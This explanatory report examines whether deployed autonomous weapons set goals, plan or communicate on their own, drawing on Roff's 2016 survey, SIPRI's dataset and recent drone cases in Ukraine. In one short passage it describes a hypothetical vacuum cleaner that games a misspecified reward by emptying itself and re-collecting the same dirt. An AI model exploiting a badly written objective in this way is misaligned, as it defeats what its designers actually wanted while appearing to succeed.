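# Whether Deployed Weapons Can Set Goals, Plan and Communicate on Their Own

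## What it means for a weapon to set a goal or make a plan

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. Some have been in service for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships, fires at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it on. The Israeli Harpy searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives on one it detects. Since 2013, states have discussed how to govern such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. They disagree on whether the discussions are about weapons already in service or weapons not yet built.

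The words "goal" and "plan" apply at several levels, from the aim of a war down to the next turn of a rudder. A 2016 survey of 284 deployed systems found that few, if any, could set goals, plan or communicate on their own. Yet some missiles in service compute their own routes, and scientists in the Second World War described torpedoes as goal-directed. These statements are compatible because the words apply at different levels in each.

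### Sense, decide, act

Every machine that carries out a physical task without human help combines the abilities to sense, decide and act, and usually repeats these steps in a cycle, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study by Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

Sensing requires a device such as a camera or radar receiver, and software to interpret the raw data. In targeting, the software commonly compares the data with a stored pattern, such as a radar signal or the image of a tank, called the target profile. The comparison is mathematical, so its errors do not resemble a person's. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an experiment in which changes too small for the human eye led software to label a picture of a lion as a library. In the acting stage, motors move fins, wheels or a gun mount, or a fuse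 sets off a warhead. Control software links sensing to acting by turning the interpreted data into a command, and its design determines whether a machine can plan.

### Reactive and deliberative control

Under reactive control, fixed rules map sensor readings to actions. Boulanin and Verbruggen's example is a landmine that detonates if the weight on it lies between two set values. The mine has no representation of outcomes and no alternatives to compare. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017) remarks that it does not "decide" to explode. Some reactive machines have a model of their surroundings. A robot vacuum cleaner may use a map of the floor to keep track of areas its sensors cannot currently reach, but rules written in advance still determine its response to each situation.

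Deliberative control adds a value function and a planner to the model of the world. The value function assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. The planner searches through possible actions, uses the model to predict where each would lead, and picks the one with the best score. A car navigation system is an everyday example. The driver enters an address, and the software compares routes by distance or fuel and chooses one. If there is a traffic jam or the driver takes a wrong turn, it computes another route, so programmers don't have to write a rule for each wrong turn. JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for the study of air power, counts such a system as technically autonomous but remarks that nobody would call it that, because the public understands the word in its philosophical sense.

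Suppose designers give a missile's software a value of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. An approach that the model predicts will succeed nine times in ten scores 0.9, one that should succeed six times in ten scores 0.6, and the planner chooses the first. If the designers also subtract points for fuel use, the second may score higher. Boulanin and Verbruggen place the homing function of the Meteor, a European long-range air-to-air missile, in this category because its control system finds the quickest and most energy-efficient route to a predetermined target.

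People write the value function that a machine maximises, and they can get it wrong. UNIDIR describes a vacuum cleaner that is scored on picking up dirt, so it might empty itself and collect the same dirt forever. Its planner would be working perfectly, but people would have given it the wrong thing to maximise. The designers of an autonomous weapon would also have to decide how much military gain, civilian harm and spent ammunition should each count in its score.

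A machine can also pursue a goal without any planning. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) counts the German Zaunkönig torpedo of the Second World War among the first guided weapons. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) used a target-seeking torpedo to explain what purpose in a machine could mean. The paper grew out of wartime work on a device to predict the paths of enemy aircraft (*The Birth of Cybernetics*). The 1943 paper defines a goal as a final condition that the machine reaches in relation to some other object. The machine pursues the goal if it keeps correcting its movement according to the remaining error, a process engineers call negative feedback. A clock doesn't pursue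 a goal in this sense, because its orderly movement leads to no final condition. Neither does a gun, because it can be fired without a target, even though a person may aim it at one.

Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that "purposeful" was a vague word and tied it to feedback to make it more precise. Under this definition, a machine needs only a sensor, a rudder and a link between them to pursue a goal. Planning requires the machine to compare actions it has not yet taken.

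Setting a goal or making a plan does not imply consciousness or free will. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that purpose, as they defined it, was fully compatible with determinism, the view that prior causes fix everything that happens. Computer scientists describe deliberative systems in more human terms, such as "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions", but Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that these are numbers and data structures. They add that flexible behaviour is not a sign of free will, since control systems "do only what they are programmed to do". That phrase fits hand-written software better than software trained on data, whose inner workings even its makers may be unable to trace. This opacity makes a machine harder to predict, but it is not a reason to think the machine has a will.

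### Five levels of goal

Scharre and Horowitz observe that a self-driving car may drive itself to a destination that a person still chooses. Military goals are nested in the same way, but with more levels. In an imagined mission, an air force wants to destroy a railway bridge behind a defended coast. It first sends a loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits over an area and then dives on a target, to attack the radars that guard the approach.

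1. The purpose of the war or mission. A government has gone to war, and a commander has decided to cut the enemy's supplies by destroying the bridge. People decide both. The munition contains no representation of a bridge, a supply line or a war.
2. The task. Staff officers order the munition to attack air-defence radars inside a box of 30 by 20 kilometres, between two and four in the morning. They enter the box and the hours as coordinates and times.
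3. The type of target. Engineers have compiled a library of radar signals, and officers pick the ones that the munition may attack. People decide here too, some of them months earlier and far from the front.
4. The individual target. The staff suspect that four radars are in the box but do not know which will be transmitting. At 2.40 the seeker registers a matching signal, and the munition attacks the radar that sent it. No person picked that radar out.
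5. The route or next step. Software works out the search pattern, the turn towards the signal and the angle of the dive.

Boulanin and Verbruggen found much the same division of labour in real loitering weapons, with people setting the area, loitering time and category of target in advance. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017) also distinguishes the type of target from the individual target. It divides lethal targeting into defining a class of target, selecting a target and engaging it. By that count, naval mines and the Phalanx are "two-thirds autonomous", because people define the class and the machine selects and engages the target. The Patriot air-defence system scores one third, because an operator must confirm each shot. The fractions deserve little weight because they treat three very different decisions as equal, and the Patriot's score applies to only one way of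 running it, since UNIDIR also lists a fully automatic mode. But the underlying distinction is sound, and it shows how much can depend on who wrote the target profile.

Whether a person or the machine chooses the individual target often depends on how long the weapon can stay in the air, and has little to do with how sophisticated its software is. Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes on radars. The Harpy can fly 500 kilometres at up to 185 kilometres an hour, which keeps it in the air for at least 2.7 hours. The HARM covers 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it flies for only about four and a half minutes. It has no time to search and is useless unless the pilot launches it at a radar that has already been located. If the imagined mission used a HARM instead, a person would choose the individual radar, even if the two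 seekers were equally simple.

AI may begin to influence the purpose at the top of the list, though not from inside weapons. Erskine and Miller (2026) examine how existing AI systems could enter state-level decisions on whether to go to war. Such systems would shape the purpose by advising people or automating part of the decision, without changing the munition over the coast.

### Why "the weapon plans" can be both true and false

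In artificial intelligence, planning means composing a set of actions into a sequence that aims at a specified goal. This definition closely follows the one in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the international standard vocabulary. Under this definition, a planner needs a goal before it can start.

If the munition's software compares several approaches to the radar and picks the one most likely to succeed, the weapon plans in the full technical sense. If it only turns towards the strongest signal, it pursues a goal by feedback, as the torpedo did. It does not plan the attack on the railway in either case. Before launch, the staff compared alternatives such as jamming the radars, flying around them or leaving the bridge alone. To plan the attack itself, the weapon would need to weigh such alternatives, using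 a model that includes the railway and a value assigned to cutting it.

Every plan creates smaller goals. Software that routes a missile through a certain point has, in a weak sense, set the goal of reaching that point. In the stronger sense, setting a goal means choosing what to achieve, as opposed to how to achieve what a person has ordered. The claim that a weapon "sets its own goals" is therefore unclear unless the person making it specifies which level of goal they mean.

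Route-finding is also the easiest kind of planning. Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, notes that the rules of movement and the vehicle's dynamics are enough to define the best path objectively once someone has supplied the destination. A drone's model of the world can be little more than maps with preferred routes, obstacles and no-fly zones. There is no comparable objective way to define the best use of an air force.

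The type of control therefore varies independently of the level of the decision, and a weapon's technical sophistication is a poor guide to which decisions people have handed over to it. A landmine follows a single rule, yet nobody chose the person who steps on it. The Meteor missile compares routes to a target that a pilot chose.

### Automatic, automated and autonomous

Scharre and Horowitz describe three words that many writers use to sort machines by complexity. "Automatic" covers simple mechanical responses, such as those of a toaster, a tripwire or a mine. "Automated" covers more elaborate rule-based systems. Some people reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves or learn, so that nobody can read their behaviour directly from the code.

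Sources define autonomy differently, so they disagree about which machines have it. Scharre and Horowitz classify self-driving cars as "automated", while Cummings classifies them as autonomous. In her definition, an automated system follows if–then rules and always gives the same output for the same input, while an autonomous one reasons with probabilities and may behave differently each time. ISO/IEC merges "automatic" and "automated" into one term and defines autonomy much more strictly, as a system's ability to change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention. Under that definition, a car that keeps the destination its passenger gives it is not autonomous. JAPCC defines autonomy in an unmanned vehicle as the ability to accomplish a pre-defined mission, and BSI (2024), a draft aviation vocabulary from the British standards body, treats it as a scale of human oversight.

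These writers are partly answering different questions. Scharre and Horowitz separate three: how closely a person supervises the machine, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs. Someone who calls a mine autonomous is thinking of supervision, while someone who objects is usually thinking of complexity. Agreeing on terms would not settle the dispute, because complexity has no natural breaks and is hard to measure from outside. Even Cummings's distinction, the clearest of the set, has a problem. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that a purely reactive vacuum cleaner may turn left or right at random when it meets an obstacle, so its behaviour varies under identical conditions even though it has not reasoned about anything.

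Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) count twelve official definitions from states and international organisations in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Calling a weapon autonomous if it selects and engages targets without further human action at least avoids the dispute over how complex a weapon must be, since a simple machine can meet that test as easily as a sophisticated one.

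### Announced, demonstrated, tried in combat, fielded

The evidence for what weapons can do varies widely in strength, so this report sorts it into four grades. A capability is announced when a company or ministry has only claimed it. It is demonstrated when the weapon has performed it in a test, usually on a range and under conditions the organisers chose. A combat trial is limited use against an enemy who jams signals, hides and sets out decoys. This is a harder test, but accounts of it often come from the maker or the army involved, and investigators can seldom tell from wreckage which mode the software was running. A fielded weapon is in service with armed forces or in regular combat use.

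The United States developed two experimental loitering munitions, LOCAAS for use against tanks and Tacit Rainbow for use against radars, but deployed neither. They are evidence of what engineers attempted, but not of what armies were willing to rely on. The Harpy was the only operational loitering munition that Scharre and Horowitz could find in 2015.

The grade has to apply to the ability in question, because a weapon can be in service while one of its advertised functions is not. For example, some of the sources that Scharre and Horowitz collected say that South Korea's sentry gun for the border with the North has a mode in which it can fire on people by itself under human supervision, while others say that a person must authorise every shot. Evidence that the gun is at the border doesn't show which sources are right.

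## How the 2016 survey measured self-determination and what it found

In the first three years of the CCW talks, delegates usually named the same two or three real examples of autonomous weapons. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) mentions the Harpy and the American Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system, which uses a land version of the Phalanx gun. Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and the University of Oxford, said in a published interview that this repetition "made it seem like there wasn't anything else to worry about" (Conn, 2016, *Autonomous Weapons*). At the 2015 CCW meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked for more data on the weapons states already had. In response, Roff built the dataset behind the 2016 survey.

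### Which weapons Roff counted

She started with the five largest arms exporters in SIPRI's ranking: the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France. She took each country's biggest manufacturers from SIPRI's list of the hundred largest arms companies. She then used only public information to look up the systems that these firms made and these countries had deployed. She worked on the wider project with Richard Moyes of Article 36, the organisation that coined the phrase "meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, funded it with a grant.

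The dataset grew during 2016. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, a set of project slides by Roff and Moyes that cites an article from September 2016, gives a count of 256 systems "to date". By 18 October, when Roff gave the Oxford lecture *An Ontology of Autonomy for Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016), the count was 284, the figure Conn published at the end of November. The slides also show 31% beside the United States, 27% beside Russia and 5% beside each of the other countries. These percentages add up to 73, not 100, so they are probably shares of world arms exports rather than of the dataset.

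The 284 entries include some systems still in development, so the number in service is somewhat lower. Roff told Conn that she had included these systems, labelled as in development, to show where the technology was heading. Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) likewise describes the database as covering "currently deployed and emerging" weapons.

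Many of the deployed systems had been in use for decades. Armies rarely replace such weapons and instead upgrade their components. In the United States, successive versions are called block 1, block 2 and block 3. Roff wanted to compare what armed forces "started with in 1967" with what they had in 2016, and to find where autonomy was introduced. The upgrades also make the data harder to code, because two weapons with the same name may run very different software.

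### From yes-or-no answers to an index

Roff broke autonomy down into separate abilities and, for each weapon, recorded 1 for every ability it had and 0 for every ability it lacked. Roff and Moyes list fifteen key variables in the slides, while Roff spoke of thirteen or fourteen indicators in her lecture and about twenty variables in the interview. The count of about twenty includes background facts, such as whether a weapon operates in the air or at sea and when it entered service.

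She then combined most of the abilities into three indices:

- Self-mobility covers moving, navigating, homing on a target and persisting, which means staying active for a long time.
- Self-direction covers identifying targets, telling them apart by their image, ranking them and acquiring them, plus an item with the label "Weapon Multi", which the slides leave unexplained.
- Self-determination covers deciding to engage, sharing information automatically, setting goals or planning, changing its own goals, and learning or adapting.

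One key variable, fire control, has a scale from 0 to 4 and appears in none of the three lists.

In her lecture, Roff described self-determination as different in kind from self-mobility and self-direction. A weapon with high levels of those two can reach a place and find a target there, but someone has told it where to go or what to look for. Self-determination is a system's ability to set its own goals, form plans and act on them. Roff associated it with cognition and will, and suggested that a machine weighing civilian harm against military advantage might need something like an artificial emotion to guide it. The survey's five variables measure much simpler abilities. For example, a missile could earn a point for sharing information by sending its position to another missile by radio, which requires no will.

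Roff and Moyes describe each index as a "weighted, normalized sum" with a maximum of 1.0. In symbols, this is most naturally

S = Σ(w·x) / Σw

where x is the 1 or 0 for each ability and w is the weight that the ability carries. The top line adds up the weights of the abilities that the weapon has. The bottom line adds up all the weights, so a weapon with every ability scores exactly 1.

If all five abilities in the self-determination index carried equal weight, a weapon that decides to engage but has none of the other four would score 1/5, or 0.2. A weapon that also shares information automatically would score 2/5, or 0.4. These examples are hypothetical and do not come from Roff's data.

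The slides do not give the actual weights, and Roff told Conn only that she weighted the variables "in different ways to normalize them". She may have judged some abilities more important than others, or she may only have wanted to put indices with different numbers of variables on the same scale. Her reason matters because giving some abilities more weight can reverse a ranking. With equal weights, a weapon that only plans scores 0.2 and ranks below the one that engages and shares information. If planning, changing goals and learning each count three times as much as the other two abilities, the weights add up to 11, so the planner scores 3/11, or 0.27, and the other weapon falls to 2/11, or 0.18.

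A single score also doesn't show which abilities a weapon has. With equal weights, ten different pairs of abilities produce a score of 0.4, including "engages and shares information" and "changes its own goals and learns". Most people would find a weapon with the second pair far more troubling. Roff and Moyes intended the scores to show trends and relative differences, which is a sensible limit because a weapon that scores 0.4 is not necessarily twice as autonomous as one that scores 0.2.

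The formula also fits poorly with Roff's own theory. In the lecture she argued that autonomy is an emergent property, one that a whole has and its parts lack. She compared it to the wetness of water and the point at which grains of sand become a pile. On this view, several abilities that are each merely automated might together make a weapon autonomous. A weighted sum cannot represent that. Learning adds 0.2 to a weapon's equal-weight score whether or not the weapon can fire without permission. To capture emergence, the formula would need terms that count only when a weapon has two or more abilities together. The individual 1s and 0s are therefore more informative than the index Roff built from them.

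### The finding and the forecast

Most "smart" (guided) weapons had high self-mobility and self-direction, but few, if any, had self-determination capabilities. This wording comes from Conn's article for the institute that funded the project. She gave no average scores or count of the exceptions, so "few, if any" is a rough summary that allows for a handful of weapons with some self-determination abilities.

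The history of guided weapons would lead one to expect this pattern, since engineers have long worked on steering and seeking. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, a press account of the study, treats homing as the earliest of the targeting technologies and dates it to the 1960s, but the Zaunkönig torpedo was already homing two decades earlier. Abilities that armed forces have bought and refined since the Second World War are bound to be more common than new ones in a list of weapons in service.

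Roff expected the gap to narrow. She wrote in the magazine *Foreign Policy* that the trend was less in hardware than in communications and target identification, including the ability to tell friend from foe. She also saw a push for systems that could learn and update their plans while deployed, and wrote that armed forces would need to give them "more things and vaguer tasks".

Roff's lecture contains examples of what a vaguer task might be. An order to fly to a certain point in space leaves almost nothing open, while an order to take a hill leaves the route, the timing and the choice of weapons to whoever carries it out. Officials had also told her that an autonomous weapon would have to understand its commander's intent, which is vaguer still. The forecast implies more self-determination because a machine has to work out more for itself when its order specifies less. Roff was not recommending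 the change, and Article 36 reports that she argued commanders could hardly know the likely effects of a weapon that learns.

Roff's finding has stronger support than her forecast. She could observe which abilities weapons had in 2016 and compare older versions with newer ones and with systems in development. But if almost every weapon scores near zero on self-determination, the index varies too little to reveal much of a trend. Her forecast depends more on the direction of development work and on her judgement of what armed forces would want. Even if armed forces need a capability, engineers may not be able to supply it, and commanders may not accept it.

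### Does deciding to engage belong in the index?

The decision to engage is the variable that fits worst with the finding. Many weapons could already make that decision in 2016. CNAS (2015), the think tank that published Scharre and Horowitz's paper, counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can engage on their own under human supervision. ICRC (2016) describes missiles and torpedoes that crews fire into an area, where on-board sensors and software select and attack a particular target. It also describes torpedoes in capsules that lie motionless underwater for long periods before they attack. If Roff had recorded a 1 for every weapon of this sort, more than a few would have had some self-determination.

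One explanation is that Conn had the other abilities in mind, since she describes the index as covering goal setting, planning and communication and does not mention engagement. Another is that Roff applied the variable narrowly. She objected to the American definition of an autonomous weapon because its key word, "select", might mean no more than "detect". In the lecture she argued that a purely defensive gun, which reacts only when it senses an incoming missile, detects and responds to a kind of target that someone else selected earlier. By this reasoning the Phalanx could score 0 for deciding to engage, although it fires without human approval.

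Engagement could just as easily be classed under self-direction, with identifying and acquiring targets. If Roff had classed it there, a Phalanx-like gun would score 0 for self-determination under equal weights instead of 0.2, and the finding would look more clear-cut. So the claim that self-determination is rare is weakest for the decision to attack and stronger for planning, changing goals and learning.

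### Other weaknesses in the coding

Roff asked about goal setting and planning in a single yes-or-no question. The answer is hard to interpret because a weapon can have one ability without the other. The Meteor missile, for example, plans its route but does not choose its target. Coding it as 1 would imply that it sets its own goals, while coding it as 0 would leave out its planning. Roff's remarks in the lecture suggest that she meant a system that plans in pursuit of goals it has set itself. On that stricter test the Meteor scores 0, and "few, if any" can be true even though some missiles compute their own routes.

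Changing goals is no easier to code. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes a newer version of the Harpy, the Harpy NG, which can attack a secondary target or ditch in a set area if it cannot find the target its operator designated. One coder might count this as the weapon changing its goal, while another might object that people entered both targets and the rule for switching between them. Researchers often handle such cases by having two people code the same material separately and measuring how often they agree. In the interview, Roff describes coding the systems herself and does not mention a second coder.

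A score of 1 also doesn't show how well a weapon does something. Popular Science uses the example of the Buk, a Soviet-designed missile launcher, and the destruction of flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. The Buk is good at finding aircraft but worse at distinguishing a large military transport from an airliner, and it would still score 1 for homing in a yes-or-no table.

Public sources add two opposite kinds of error. Armed forces keep some functions secret, so a coder may record 0 where the true answer is 1. Manufacturers exaggerate in their brochures, so a coder may record 1 for an ability the weapon lacks. Both problems are probably worst for self-determination, because an outsider can see a missile's seeker and measure its range but can't tell from a photograph whether its software compares plans. Watts and Bode, who relied on similar material, warn that their entries are indicative and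 that they cannot know whether armed forces use every function a weapon may contain. They wrote "No Data Available" where they found nothing. Roff's key variables allow only 1 and 0, so a 0 can mean either that the weapon lacks the ability or that the sources don't mention it.

### Countries and companies the survey missed

The five countries Roff chose accounted for most of the world's arms trade, but the biggest exporters don't necessarily have the most autonomous weapons. Countries that sell expensive ships, aircraft and air-defence systems rank higher in exports. The five did not include Israel, which makes the Harpy, or South Korea, which has the sentry gun whose firing mode is disputed. A list of the hundred largest arms companies also leaves out small firms, including makers of cheap drones.

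Roff's rule excludes the Harpy from the survey. She looked for weapons from each country's own top manufacturers, and an Israeli firm makes the Harpy, although China uses it, according to Watts and Bode. Roff may not have applied the rule strictly. Article 36 illustrates its account of the study with a Typhoon aircraft carrying Brimstone missiles, which were developed by Britain. Like Israel, Britain was not one of the five countries. The likely explanation is that the missile's maker, MBDA, is a European group with French and German branches.

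Adding the original Harpy would hardly have changed the result. It would earn a point for deciding to engage, but people choose its mission and type of target, and nothing in Watts and Bode's description of its search suggests that it learns. With equal weights, it would score 0.2. The gap in coverage matters more when the finding is given as a percentage, because Roff picked countries and companies deliberately, so her list is not a random sample of the world's weapons. Each entry also counts once, regardless of how many of that weapon an army has.

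Another problem is that the survey scores weapons one at a time. Roff herself warned in the interview against picturing an autonomous weapon as a single platform acting in isolation, since the risks change when machines connect to one another. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) similarly proposes treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. A missile may do no planning while software at headquarters plans for it. Roff's method correctly gives that missile 0 for planning, but the score could mislead someone who wants to know how much of the planning people still do.

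### SIPRI's dataset and what came after

A year after Roff's survey, Boulanin and Verbruggen published SIPRI's study with its own dataset, which held 381 systems from twelve countries as of April 2017. The countries were Roff's five plus Britain, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. The dataset also includes unarmed military robots and systems still in development, so its larger total does not mean that SIPRI found more autonomous weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the dataset as non-comprehensive and the guided munitions in their appendix as a non-representative sample.

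Like Roff, they thought it more useful to ask which functions a machine performs by itself than whether it is autonomous as a whole. They recorded each system's type, purpose, users, stage of development and autonomous capabilities. They sorted the capabilities into mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (which includes the ability of machines to work in teams) and the monitoring of a system's own condition. Their report discusses each area separately and doesn't combine them into a score for self-determination. It therefore avoids the problem of how to weight them, but has no figure to compare with Roff's index.

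The results are still compatible. Boulanin and Verbruggen found weapons that acquire and engage targets on their own, which confirms that the decision to engage was the one weapons already widely made themselves. Most of these weapons were defensive, and loitering weapons were the only offensive type known to do this. They judged the use of machine learning in weapons to be still experimental, which supports Roff's finding on learning, one of the five abilities in her index. SIPRI also included Israel and South Korea, so it is less likely that Roff missed a whole class of goal-setting weapons because of her choice of countries. But both teams relied heavily on open sources, so both could have missed a secret function.

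Nobody appears to have repeated either survey since. The closest successor is Watts and Bode's catalogue of April 2023, which covers 24 loitering munitions from around the world: three for attacking radars, eight for attacking armoured vehicles and thirteen for attacking people. Their companion report, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), covers the use of such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. The catalogue describes each weapon in much more detail than a row of 1s and 0s, but it leaves out missiles, ships, air defences and everything else in Roff's list.

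| | 2016 survey | SIPRI dataset | Loitering munitions catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Autumn 2016 | April 2017 | April 2023 |
| Entries | 284 | 381 | 24 |
| Countries | Five largest arms exporters | Twelve, including Israel | Worldwide sample |
| Contents | Deployed weapons, some in development | Weapons and unarmed robots, deployed or in development | Loitering munitions only |
| Treatment of autonomy | Mostly yes-or-no variables, combined into three indices | Capabilities by function | Written description of each weapon |

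Roff's data are now ten years old, and some entries are more out of date than others. A missile that entered service in the 1980s and still runs its original software has the same abilities as it did in 2016. Other weapons may have gained new functions through upgrades that left their name and appearance unchanged, and weapons adopted since then are missing. An updated survey would need to record each weapon's software version, separate goal setting from planning, and mark unknown answers as unknown.

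## Goal setting: what people fix in advance and what the weapon chooses

Roff asked about goal setting and planning in a single question. Goal setting is easier to judge on its own, by tracing an order from the officers who issue it, through the settings that people enter and a machine applies, to the object the weapon hits.

### From an order to a target

Before launch, people usually set a target profile that describes what the weapon may attack, the area where it may attack, a time limit for the search, and a priority rule for choosing among objects that match the profile at the same time. After launch, the weapon detects objects with its sensors, compares each with the profile and attacks a match.

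Boulanin and Verbruggen date this kind of matching software to the 1970s and found that weapons in 2017 still worked on the same principle. The software typically recognised tanks by their shape and height, missiles by their speed or radio emissions, and submarines by their sound. It ranked matches by strict criteria people had set beforehand, and it couldn't learn new types of target once deployed.

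The software relied only on the profile. It ignored whatever didn't match, but it could not tell whether civilians were standing beside a tank or whether the tank's crew had surrendered. The only exception Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of was the SGR-A1, a now-retired South Korean sentry gun that could recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender.

In many systems with some automated targeting, a person still decides whether to attack. Of the 154 such systems in SIPRI's dataset, 50 only helped a person make that decision, while 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement. Public sources were unclear about 31, and the remaining 24 were surveillance systems, nearly all of them unarmed.

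### Phalanx, Iron Dome and the Harpy

A warship's crew decides when to switch the Phalanx gun to automatic. From then on, its radar searches the surrounding sky, and its computer checks whether each contact is coming closer, is moving at a speed between a set minimum and maximum, and could still turn and hit the ship. If a contact meets all these conditions, the gun opens fire, tracks its own bullets by radar and corrects its aim. The computer chooses which contact to shoot at and when, using tests and limits that people set in advance.

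The tests do not check whether the object is friendly. During an exercise in 1996, the crew of the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri wanted their Phalanx to hit a practice target towed by an American A-6, but the gun locked on to the aircraft and shot it down. Both airmen survived.

Israel's Iron Dome, which has intercepted short-range rockets since 2011, also takes into account where a rocket will land. Its radar measures the rocket's position and speed, and software uses these to predict the landing point. For example, ignoring air resistance, a rocket at the top of its arc, 2,000 metres up and moving forward at 200 metres a second, will fall for √(2 × 2,000 / 9.81), or about 20 seconds, and land about four kilometres further on. Iron Dome lets the rocket fall if the map shows an empty field there, and prepares to launch an interceptor if it shows a town.

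People decide in advance what is worth defending by marking the places to protect, and the software works out which rockets threaten them. Soldiers supervise the interceptor launches, but a soldier with seconds to confirm one depends heavily on the software's prediction.

The Harpy differs from both because it searches for its targets. Officers choose the kinds of radar, the search area and the loitering time. The Ukrainian news report *Без втручання людей* (InternetUA, 2026) notes that the weapon, in service since the 1990s, can then find and attack a radar whose position nobody knew at launch.

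| | Phalanx | Iron Dome | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people define as a target | An approaching object within set speed limits | A rocket on course for a protected place | A radar whose signal is in the stored library |
| Where it may attack | Within the gun's range of the ship | Around the places marked for protection | Inside a search area |
| For how long | While the crew leaves automatic mode on | While the battery is operating | For the loitering time |
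| What the machine settles | Which object to shoot at, and when | Where each rocket will land and which to ignore | Which radar to attack, and when |

Newer radar-hunting weapons don't necessarily leave more decisions to the machine. The Mini Harpy of 2019 adds a camera, and a person watching the video approves the strike and can stop it until the last moment, according to *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), a paper for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The manufacturer also advertises a "fully autonomous" option, which Kayser thinks most likely means that the weapon attacks without approval.

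Russia has begun to fit radar seekers to its Geran-2 attack drones so that they can detect and strike Ukrainian air-defence radars. The evidence comes from parts that Defence Intelligence of Ukraine recovered and described in *War&Sanctions* (2026). The parts show that these drones can home in on a radar signal, but not whether Russian crews send them to search for radars the crews haven't located.

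### Drones that attack a target an operator has marked

Jamming has been the main reason to give drones more autonomy in Ukraine. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching its video, and a jammer near the target can cut the link seconds before impact. Software that steers the drone for the last stretch solves this problem without choosing a target.

An account in the AI Incident Database describes one such strike, on a building in Borysivka. Russian jamming had defeated earlier attempts, so a Ukrainian pilot tried a Bumblebee, a drone supplied by a venture under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The pilot found the building with the drone's camera, a colleague checked the picture against a digital map, and they agreed it was the target. The pilot then locked on and flipped a switch, and the drone dived without further guidance. People had chosen the individual building,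 so the drone only had to steer itself there.

Russia has similar drones. The developers of the Tyuvik announced its serial production in May 2025 and say it strikes by itself after operators have determined the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. This is the developers' own claim, but it is a modest one, and the technique is now common. In August 2026, Ukraine's official online marketplace for military units offered 46 drone products with AI, including modules for recognising targets and for automatic guidance in the final approach. ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026) takes the number from Ukraine's defence ministry. The ministry wants machine vision and AI on every drone at the front.

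Some Ukrainian drones can recognise dozens of categories of military object. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting, describes how operators set parameters before launch and software then helps to find and classify targets. It also reports Ukraine's statement that strikes using AI rose tenfold in 2026. That figure covers all uses of AI, so it is poor evidence that more drones are choosing targets. For example, it would include strikes by the Bumblebee, which leaves less of the choice to the machine than a Harpy from the 1990s.

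### Drones reported to search and strike by themselves

The V2U is the clearest case of a drone in regular combat use that reportedly picks its own targets. Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine by June 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence says its key feature is the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain (UNITED24 Media, *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*). According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*, its target profile consists of stored images of valuable equipment such as tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences, and it may search for such equipment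 as far as 60 kilometres behind the front.

Much of this coverage goes back to the same intelligence service. It has physical access to captured drones, which makes it a much better source than a brochure, but it also works for one side in the war. An operator can also take manual control of the V2U through a Ukrainian mobile-phone SIM card. There is good evidence that the V2U has been used in combat and reasonable evidence that it can select targets, but there is no public count of the strikes in which it did select them.

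Another Russian drone, a small Molniya, exploded beside a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. It killed three people, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, according to Kramer (2026) in The New York Times. Meduza's summary of that report, *NYT* (2026), describes the drone as "guided entirely" by an experimental AI system. But The Insider's summary adds that operators had directed it to that particular petrol station. The drone selected a target only in the last part of the flight, reportedly after training to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building and never reached a tank.

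*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators recovered an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI programs, with unencrypted object-recognition software that they could read. This is better evidence than usual because readable code can reveal what a drone was built to look for, which photographs of wreckage cannot. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) relays the claim that these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. That claim needs a qualification, because people picked the place and the type of object, and the machine only had to pick a tank.

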